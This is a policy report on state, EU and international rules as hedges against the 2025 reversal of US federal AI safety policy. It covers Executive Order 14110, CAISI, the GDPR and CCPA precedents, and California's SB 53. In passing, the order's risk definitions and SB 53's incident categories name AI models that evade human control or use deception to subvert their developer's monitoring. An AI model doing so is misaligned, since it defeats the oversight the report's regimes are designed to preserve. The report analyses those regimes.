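# State, Foreign and International Law as Hedges Against US Federal AI Policy Reversal

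## What Washington reversed and what a hedge would have to preserve

US federal policy on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has rested mainly on executive orders, which are written instructions from the president to federal agencies. Because an executive order needs no vote in Congress, a later president can withdraw it by signing another one. President Joe Biden set out a safety policy by executive order in October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and his administration later tried to stop the states from writing their own AI rules. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on the most capable models, the European Union (EU) began to apply its AI Act, and international bodies set up reporting schemes and treaties.

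A policy reversal, like that of January 2025, occurs when a new government withdraws or inverts the previous government's AI safety policy. A hedge is a rule or institution in another venue that preserves a safety requirement if national policy drops it. A venue is a body with power to set or supervise rules, such as a state, a foreign regulator or an international organisation. The requirements at issue concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models, which US state laws define as those trained with more than 10^26 operations (elementary calculations such as additions or multiplications). This kind of threshold goes back to Biden's order, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

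### What the 2023 order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and much of it concerns the government's own conduct. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, classifies the order as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector.

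Section 4.2 was the part that did reach AI companies. In it, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require continuing reports from every company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, works across many contexts, and performs well (or would after easy modification) at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards still met the definition, which makes sense because someone who steals a model may be able to remove its safeguards.

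Companies had to report their training activities and plans, including their defences against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters), how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the model's capacity to replicate itself.

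A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, so the order also set provisional numerical thresholds. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report any cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

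The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president obtain information from industry to make sure that it can support national defence. Commerce could therefore require companies to report information, but section 4.2 did not let it forbid a training run or hold back a release. A company whose tests showed that its model gave real help to a would-be bomb-maker had to report the result, but the order did not stop it from releasing the model. The section also did not require companies to run any particular test.

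The government's own testing of AI models was voluntary for developers. Commerce set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and by the order's first anniversary the institute had signed agreements with two leading developers and finished testing one new model before its release, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The two developers were OpenAI and Anthropic.

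The United States thus never had binding federal limits on frontier models for California or Brussels to preserve. It required companies to report to the government and had a voluntary arrangement for testing. It imposed no general duty to disclose anything to the public, because Commerce had to keep the companies' answers confidential. The question for every other venue is which duties to report, test and disclose survived or first arose there.

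### The rule that Commerce never finished

Commerce met the 90-day deadline on 26 January 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that the government had used the Defense Production Act to compel these reports. By October 2024 the companies had notified Commerce of red-team results, plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed.

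A survey yields only one round of answers, so the bureau needed a regulation to create a standing duty. On 11 September 2024 it published a draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Under the draft, any US company that had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months, would notify the bureau by email every quarter. The same rule would apply to large computing clusters. The company would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clear up any remaining points. A company that fell below the thresholds would still have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. The duty would also cover the foreign branches of US companies.

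The burden was small. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them wealthy technology firms, and that the work would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year. It also conceded that the 10^26 line lay above all or virtually all models then in use. The regime was aimed at the next generation of models and would have given the government little information about those already on sale.

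Public comment on the proposed reporting rule closed on 11 October 2024. The presidency changed hands a little over three months later with no final version in force, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* lists the rule only as a proposal. The reversal therefore left a precedent for compulsory reporting and one round of answers, but no regulation that a company could cite or a court could enforce.

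### What the revocation ended and what carried on

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, with a single line in Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda on 20 January 2025. Its opening statement of purpose covers diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, but gives no reason specific to AI. Trump also instructed two White House officials to review everything that agencies had done under the cancelled orders, and ordered a separate review of all the previous administration's national security memoranda. One of those, from October 2024, had made the AI Safety Institute the centre of the government's testing of advanced models.

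Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the reasons three days later. It describes existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review every regulation, directive and policy that agencies had adopted under Biden's order and identify those that might conflict with the new goal. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind them, and grant every available exemption in the meantime. A proposed reporting rule that cited the revoked order as part of its legal authority could not survive these instructions.

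Strictly speaking, the January 2025 revocation ended only the president's instruction to collect reports. It left the Defense Production Act intact, so a president who wanted the same information could still have demanded it that month. Companies no longer had a duty to report, and the government lost reports that had only begun to arrive and that the public had not been able to see.

Trump's order also called for an action plan within 180 days, and the administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. It opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", but it also makes recommendations broadly consistent with Biden's policy: to build up AI evaluation, invest in research on interpretability and control, and keep the government at the forefront of assessing national security risks in frontier models. CSIS reads these as a continuation of earlier US policy, though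 it adds that few details had emerged about how the administration would carry them out. The plan was guidance to agencies and put no duty on developers.

The testing institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's guidance and agreements were voluntary. CAISI stayed within NIST and was still to sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for national security risks. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

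That is largely right about the testing, and by mid-2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI as partners. But CAISI's remit changed. The department's examples of the risks it should concentrate on are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and they omit loss of human control, which Biden's order had named among the dangers. CAISI also took on the job of representing the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The federal body that knows most about frontier models is therefore officially responsible for resisting some of the foreign rules that might serve as hedges.

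### The main dates, October 2023 to December 2026

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 26 January 2024: Commerce sends developers its mandatory survey.
- 11 September 2024: Commerce proposes quarterly reporting.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179.
- 3 June 2025: Commerce renames the AI Safety Institute as CAISI.
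- July 2025: The administration publishes America's AI Action Plan.
- September 2025: California's governor signs the state's frontier AI law, S.B. 53.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act. Trump signs Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is directed against state AI laws.
- March 2026: The White House sends Congress its recommendations for a national AI law.
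- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on voluntary government access to new models.
- 12 June 2026: The government issues an export control directive on two Anthropic models.
- August 2026: The administration completes a voluntary testing framework, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported.
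- September 2026: The framework is still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Both chambers of Congress have dozens of AI bills before them, by the count of Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.
- Around the start of November 2026: The administration declines to hand over key documents on the framework, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

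The entries for 2026 show that federal policy shifted again after Trump's changes in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in the June 2026 order resemble tasks in the order Trump revoked. The June order is voluntary, though, and did not restore the general duty to report.

### Four tests for a hedge

Whether hedging is a good idea is disputed. The Trump administration regards the requirements it removed as obstacles, companies bear costs when they must satisfy several venues, and a venue outside Washington can preserve a bad rule as easily as a good one. The four tests below cover only whether a requirement survives in a form that matters. Biden's order is a useful first case.

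A hedge has to bind US developers, since most of the companies that build frontier models are American. A foreign or international rule therefore needs jurisdiction over them, usually because they sell in the territory concerned. A state has jurisdiction over the companies that operate there. A pledge that a company can drop without consequence is weaker than a legal duty, even if its wording is stricter. Section 4.2 of Biden's order made reporting mandatory but left testing voluntary.

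A hedge would also have to cover both models and events. A threshold in training operations is easy to apply, but it goes out of date as developers get more ability from less computation. Biden's order dealt with this by telling Commerce to update the numbers regularly, which is not possible with a figure fixed in a statute. The draft federal rule would have given the government notice of a training run up to six months ahead, but it set no separate deadline for reporting an accident. A law that makes developers report serious incidents within hours or days would therefore go beyond anything Washington gave up.

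Enforcement is harder to judge from the text of a law. It requires an authority with staff, a penalty large enough to matter to a rich company, and some evidence that the authority has used its powers. Companies did answer Commerce's survey, but their answers were confidential, so nobody outside the government could check whether they were complete.

The fourth test is whether Washington can undo the rule. Biden's order failed it because revoking the order took only one signature. State and foreign rules are harder to remove, but they are still vulnerable. Congress can override state law (preemption). The federal executive can sue a state, withhold money from it, or threaten a foreign government with tariffs. Some state laws also contain a federal equivalence clause, which lets a developer meet a state duty by complying with a recognised federal standard. If that standard is weak, the clause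 weakens the state duty too.

This last test deserves the most weight, because a hedge matters only when federal policy has failed. Suppose a president drops the federal safety policy in one term out of every four, and a state rule stands in the other three terms but falls in that one. The rule is in force 75 percent of the time, but it is almost useless as a hedge because it duplicates the federal rule and disappears along with it. The relevant probability is that the rule stands given that Washington has changed course, which can be far lower than the probability that it stands in an average year.

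A hedge's value also depends on how long it lasts. A president can revoke an order in a day, but overriding a state statute takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and changing an EU law takes the EU's own legislators. A rule that lasts two or three years before it is overridden still covers several generations of models. Drafting affects how long a rule lasts. A state that writes a threshold of 10^26 operations into its own statute keeps that threshold when a federal order is revoked, while a state that had defined its models as "those covered by Executive Order 14110" would have had a statute that relied on a revoked order from 20 January 2025.

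## How European and Californian privacy law filled a gap left by Congress

Consumer privacy is the best-documented case of rules made outside Washington binding US technology companies. Congress has passed laws on health and financial data but never a general consumer privacy law. The EU began enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018, and California's legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) the following month. These laws filled a gap in federal law, whereas a hedge against a policy reversal has to replace a federal policy that has been withdrawn. Both kinds of law reach US companies in much the same way, however, and researchers have had eight years to measure the effects of the privacy laws.

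### Whom the two laws reach

The EU's previous privacy law, a 1995 directive, covered a company based elsewhere only if it used equipment on EU territory. Article 3 of the GDPR applies much more broadly. It covers any organisation that handles personal data in the course of running an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing takes place. It also covers an organisation with no EU establishment if it offers goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) explains that regulators consider factors such as language, currency and marketing when deciding whether a site is aimed at Europeans. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

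The GDPR does not, however, cover everything a company does. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, said in guidelines of November 2019 that Article 3 applies to a particular processing activity and not to the company as a whole, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Adopts Final Version of Guidelines on Territorial Scope of the GDPR*. A US retailer that sells to Germans must follow the GDPR for its German customers but can handle its American customers' data as US law allows.

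The CCPA covers for-profit companies that do business in California and meet at least one of three thresholds: having more than $25 million in annual revenue; buying, selling or sharing the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year; or earning at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. The law is also weaker than the GDPR on tracking, because it lets websites track visitors until they opt out, while European websites generally need consent first.

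Small changes to these thresholds affect how many companies the law covers. A 2020 amendment doubled the CCPA's original threshold of 50,000 consumers. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) tracked 2,429 websites that had offered an opt-out link in November 2022, and found that many removed the link without replacing it once the change took effect. The study estimates that the higher threshold removed about 24 percent of companies from the law's reach.

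### The California effect and the Brussels effect

A law can also change what companies do where it does not apply. The political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect" in a 1995 book, with the state's car emission standards as a leading example. He argued that companies that already had to meet a strict standard lobbied for similar rules elsewhere, as Frankenreiter notes in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022). Most people now give a different explanation, that carmakers build every car to California's standard because one design is cheaper than two.

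Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, applied the idea to the EU, coining the term "Brussels effect" and developing it in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and *Exporting standards* (2015). In her account, the EU can set rules for the world without anyone's agreement if five conditions hold. First, its market must be large enough that companies will not abandon it, and the EU had nearly 450 million inhabitants when the GDPR came in. Second, it needs the regulatory capacity to write detailed rules and punish violations. Third, its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, or companies would have no stricter standard to adopt abroad. Fourth, the targets must be inelastic, or unable to move away from the rule. Consumers meet this condition because they stay where they live, while capital can leave.

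The fifth condition, non-divisibility, is that a company cannot easily split its product or conduct by region. This depends partly on whether a separate version brings in more money than it costs. If a separate American version of a website costs $10 million a year to maintain and brings in $50 million more in advertising than the European version would, the company will run both. If it costs $50 million and brings in only $10 million more, Americans will get the European version.

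Other legislatures can also copy a law, which Bradford treats as a separate channel of influence. The GDPR encourages copying because personal data can flow freely from the EU to countries whose data protection the European Commission has judged adequate. *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (Johnson, 2024) cites a count of 162 countries with data privacy laws by early 2023, up from 120 in 2017. *Global Data Privacy* (Schwartz, 2019) questions whether the EU's market power alone explains the spread of such laws.

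Companies can easily withdraw a voluntary practice, whereas a law copied from another jurisdiction stays until the legislature repeals it. Airbnb's US privacy policy of April 2018 let any user ask the company to erase their personal information. In January 2019 the company changed the policy to say users could do so "in certain jurisdictions".

### What US companies changed for Americans

Google and Facebook announced in 2018 that their new privacy terms would apply everywhere, and commentators took this as proof of the Brussels effect. Frankenreiter tested whether other companies did the same. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019, including 357 popular US sites run by companies outside the EU. These sites added an average of almost 20 percent new text in the two weeks around the GDPR's start. But only 66 of them rewrote their policies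 as heavily as Google and Facebook, and 133 added nothing between April and July 2018.

New privacy policy text did not always give Americans new rights. Pinterest listed GDPR rights in its US policy but reserved them for European users. Amazon and WhatsApp rewrote their European policies and did not change their American ones. Frankenreiter measured the rights themselves using a sample of 150 US sites, hand-coded against nine GDPR requirements. By October 2018, 34.7 percent of the sites met more than half the requirements for European customers, and 6.7 percent did so for Americans.

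Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) reached a more favourable result in *Filling the Void*, finding that 75 percent of 177 firms used the same privacy policy for their US and EU websites. The best predictor of European-style terms for Americans was an office in the EU, which they think may reflect the influence of in-house lawyers and compliance staff. They found no evidence that firms acted out of fear of EU sanctions. Their sample differs from Frankenreiter's, and a shared policy does not prove equal rights, as Pinterest's shows. Davis says in NYU Law's *Catching Spills* that many US policies still fall short of the GDPR. Frankenreiter's figures are the better guide to what Americans received, because his coding recorded which customers could use each right.

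Privacy policies only state what websites promise to do, so Peukert and colleagues measured what the sites did. They followed more than 110,000 sites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after, and counted the outside domains each site contacted when a page loaded. Advertisers and analytics firms use such connections to track visitors. The table gives the immediate change in May 2018.

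| Website and main audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU site, EU audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU site, audience elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Site elsewhere, EU audience | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Site elsewhere, audience elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row shows the Brussels effect in its pure form, which was real but small, and it faded. By November 2018, sites outside the law's reach were contacting more third-party domains than before the GDPR. The study had no clean control group, since the GDPR could have influenced websites anywhere, but it ruled out several other explanations for the sudden drop.

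Years later, websites still tracked Europeans much less than everyone else. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, loaded 525 globally popular sites through servers in ten countries. Visitors from the EU encountered 50.5 percent fewer tracker connections on average than visitors from elsewhere. California, despite its own law, was one of the two places with the most tracking. About 28 percent of the sites showed cookie banners in all ten countries, which they count as a moderate Brussels effect. They conclude that EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield", which protects people in Europe from US advertising practices and does much less for anyone else.

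### Twenty-four state laws and no federal one

Other states gave Americans more protection, at least on paper, by copying these laws. Johnson counted nine states with general consumer privacy laws by June 2023. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, counted 20 at the start of 2026 and 24 by the middle of the year, after Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont passed theirs. Other counts are slightly lower because they were made earlier or used narrower definitions.

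The requirement spread to these states in a weaker form, and most of them copied Virginia's law rather than California's. Under the four newest laws, only the state attorney general can enforce the rules, and must first give a company 30 to 60 days to fix a violation, according to Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026). Perkins Coie's *Oklahoma and Alabama Headline Busy Spring Privacy Legislation* notes that the Oklahoma and Alabama laws differ from earlier ones mostly by removing duties.

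Two disputes have blocked a federal privacy law. The first is over preemption, because companies want a single national rule to replace state laws. The second is over a private right of action, which would let individuals sue companies without waiting for a regulator. Consumer groups see these lawsuits as the only enforcement that does not depend on a regulator's budget, while business groups expect a great many class actions. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) notes that even California allows such suits only in limited cases, generally after data breaches.

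The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a 2022 bill, would have overridden most state privacy laws in exchange for letting individuals sue, starting two years after it took effect. It would have spared some state provisions, including Illinois's law on biometric data. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2, with both votes against coming from Californian Democrats. California's governor and its privacy agency objected that the bill would replace a stronger state law and stop the state from improving it. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and also a Californian, never brought the bill to a vote of the full House. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, thought the bill's enforcement provisions were too weak.

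Cantwell and the Republican chair of the House committee, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, tried a similar bargain in April 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). House Republican leaders objected to the lawsuits it would allow. Civil rights groups turned against the bill when a revised draft dropped its protections against discrimination. In June 2024, the committee cancelled its vote on the bill shortly before the session was due to begin.

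In 2017 a preemption clause in a federal privacy law would have displaced very little, but by 2022 it would have displaced a law already in force in California, the state with the largest House delegation. Each later state law gave more members of Congress something to defend, and gave companies another reason to want a national rule. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler see a similar ambiguity in the GDPR's influence, which can make a federal law easier to pass or make reform seem less urgent.

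In 2026 House Republicans proposed the SECURE Data Act, which would replace 22 state laws, according to *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026). Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reported that supporters at a June hearing called it a commonsense extension of existing state laws, while opponents called it a weak framework that favoured companies. Supporters can make that case because most state laws already resemble Virginia's, which is weaker than California's. A federal ceiling at Virginia's level would therefore reduce protections much more in California than in most other states. *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), from the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, counted 49 privacy bills before Congress by September 2026.

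California's law has survived for eight years, largely because Congress could not agree. This protection is useful, but it depends on Congress remaining deadlocked.

### Data about residents and models in training

The GDPR applies to a US company when it deals with people in Europe. An AI developer can train a frontier model in Texas and use it for months on its own research without serving anyone in Europe. Some of the dangers in Biden's order, such as a model evading human control or the theft of its weights, could arise in that period. A law that depends on customers would not apply until the company wanted to sell. The EU AI Act has this limitation because it mainly covers models placed on the EU market. A state where the developer has its offices and staff can regulate it more directly.

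The condition that targets cannot move also holds less well for AI. European consumers stay in Europe, but a developer can train its models elsewhere and launch late in Europe or not at all. A developer can credibly threaten to hold back one product for a few months, but a permanent threat is less credible from a company that needs worldwide revenue to pay for its computing.

Non-divisibility, on the other hand, favours the spread of AI rules. A website can work out where a visitor is and load fewer trackers for Europeans, which is why the Brussels effect on tracking was so small. An AI developer normally trains one model and sells it everywhere. If a law requires a test for bioweapons assistance before release, any flaw the developer fixes as a result is fixed for Americans too. The closest legal comparison is the EU's review of large mergers between foreign companies that do enough business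 in Europe, since two companies cannot merge everywhere except Europe.

Disclosure spreads just as easily, because anyone in Washington or Brussels can read a safety framework that a developer publishes to satisfy California. It is much easier for companies to vary answer filters, release dates and confidential reports to regulators by region, and the record on privacy suggests that they will when that is profitable. The privacy precedent therefore supports relying on state, foreign and international law for testing and publication more than for rules about how a company treats its users or what it does with unreleased models.

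### The case that privacy law cost too much and achieved too little

Critics of the GDPR have a good deal of evidence. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation* (Yun 2024) reviews 31 studies and finds modest gains in data protection, but also fewer startups, less innovation and more concentrated markets. Johnson also finds that smaller firms suffered more, but considers the evidence on innovation mixed. Websites that cut back on outside vendors tended to keep the biggest ones, so Google gained market share even though it lost business. In one German survey that Johnson cites, 35 percent of firms said data protection rules hampered their innovation and 4.7 percent said the opposite.

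Much of this cost came from the GDPR's breadth, since it applies to a village sports club as well as to Meta. Frontier AI laws are far narrower, and the state laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The burden on small firms is therefore a weak objection to these laws as written, but it would become a stronger one if falling computing costs brought many smaller developers above a fixed computing threshold.

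Enforcement is the more serious problem. Regulators had issued 1,279 public GDPR fines by September 2022, worth €2 billion, but most were for €10,000 or less. A multinational can also choose its lead regulator by choosing where to put its European headquarters, which rewards countries with lenient authorities. In California, almost 30 percent of the websites that very probably fell under the CCPA had no opt-out link, according to *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024). Some had a lawful reason, since 43 of the 148 such sites the study examined stated that they did not sell personal information.

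Large penalties seem to work on large foreign companies. Johnson describes research in which websites with few European visitors cut more of their outside vendors than sites that served mainly Europeans. This is probably because the fine depends on global revenue, so a company with little European business risks a large fine for a small income. Most frontier developers are American companies that earn much of their money outside Europe, so a fine based on global revenue would give them a similar incentive.

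However, outsiders discovered most of these failures. Anyone with a server in Frankfurt and another in Los Angeles can load the same page from both and count the trackers. Outsiders cannot check this way whether an AI company ran the tests in its safety framework or how it uses an unreleased model. A regulator of frontier AI would need inspection powers, or company employees willing to report what they have seen.

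## California's frontier AI law and its first year

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, regulates the developers of AI models rather than the sale of the models. It applies to a company from the moment it starts training a frontier model, even if nobody outside the company ever uses it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, more than eleven months after Trump revoked Biden's order. Between the revocation and the date SB 53 took effect, no state or federal law required developers to report on the safety of their frontier models.

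### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was the second attempt at a frontier AI law by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. His first bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024. It would have required companies that build large models to test them for the potential to harm people (Myrow, 2024, *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*). Eight of California's members of Congress were among its opponents. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

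Newsom then turned to a working group of academics and policy experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies manage their own risks but must disclose enough for others to check. Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53, previously a narrower bill, around these recommendations, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (July 2025).

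SB 53 makes developers responsible for describing their safety practices truthfully and, if they are large, for following them, whereas SB 1047 would have made them responsible for whether their models were safe.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No limit on release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
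| Outside checks | Independent audit every year from 2026 | Developer describes how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | For violations causing harm or imminent danger, 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties than SB 53. A developer that spent $1 billion on the computation for a model could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation that hurt someone. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell 2025) attributes the loss of safety and liability provisions to lobbying by the technology industry. SB 53 requires more transparency than SB 1047, including a public report with each new model and regular summaries of the risks from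 models that companies use only internally.

### Who is covered and what they must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 training operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

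Only large frontier developers, a category defined by revenue, have to publish a safety framework. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train the most capable model in the world without having to publish a framework, although it would still have to report serious incidents.

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so SB 53 does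 not protect against dangers that the government lawfully creates.

The safety framework has to cover ten subjects. Among them are:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards that then apply
- the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- the security of unreleased model weights
- the way the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
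- the risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

The developer must follow its framework and review it every year. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 does not set a minimum standard for any of these subjects. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company can therefore obey the law with a weak framework, or weaken a strong one as long as it publishes its reasons. The duty to comply with its own framework could also push a company towards vague promises, since precise ones are easier to break. But a published framework lets journalists, investors and employees compare a company's actions with its promises.

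Each time a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report. Every report must include basic information such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The system cards that many companies already publish with new models can serve as the report. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

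### Reports to the state, whistleblowers and penalties

Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters. The law recognises four kinds:

- **Stolen or altered weights:** unauthorised access to, or changes to, a frontier model's weights that result in death or bodily injury.
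- **Catastrophic harm:** harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. The theft of a frontier model's weights, which Biden's order treated as a central danger, does not count until someone is hurt.

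The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, such as the police and not necessarily the Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. California could therefore give the federal government information that it no longer collects itself.

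Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries cover the period before release, which laws that apply only when a model has customers do not cover. However, developers only have to summarise assessments they have made, and the state gets no access to the model.

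The state has to rely partly on employees to learn what companies leave out. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to silence or punish a covered employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. A "covered employee" is only someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

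Only the attorney general can sue over breaches of the law's reporting and disclosure rules. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish or report what the law requires, make materially false or misleading statements, or break their own frameworks. A false statement made in good faith is not a violation if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

### What began in January 2026 and what begins in 2027

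All the duties on developers began on 1 January 2026. The later deadlines apply to state agencies and are listed in Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, a law firm's summary written before Newsom signed the bill.

By 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing an annual anonymised report on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must begin a similar report on whistleblower disclosures. The Department of Technology must start reviewing each year whether the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer still fit. It can only make recommendations, so changing the 10^26 threshold would still take a new law. A plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, is due by the same date if the legislature funds it.

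The public had no official count of incidents during the law's first year because the state kept the reports confidential and the first annual summary was not yet due.

### Frameworks and the first alleged breach

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 took effect. The legislature acknowledged this in the law's findings, but added that not all developers reported consistently enough. The law's main effect on these companies was to let the attorney general enforce commitments they could previously have dropped quietly.

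Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law, SB 53, in December 2025 and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary document. This separation is a drawback for the public because a company can put its firmest commitments in the voluntary document, where breaking them would probably not violate its SB 53 framework.

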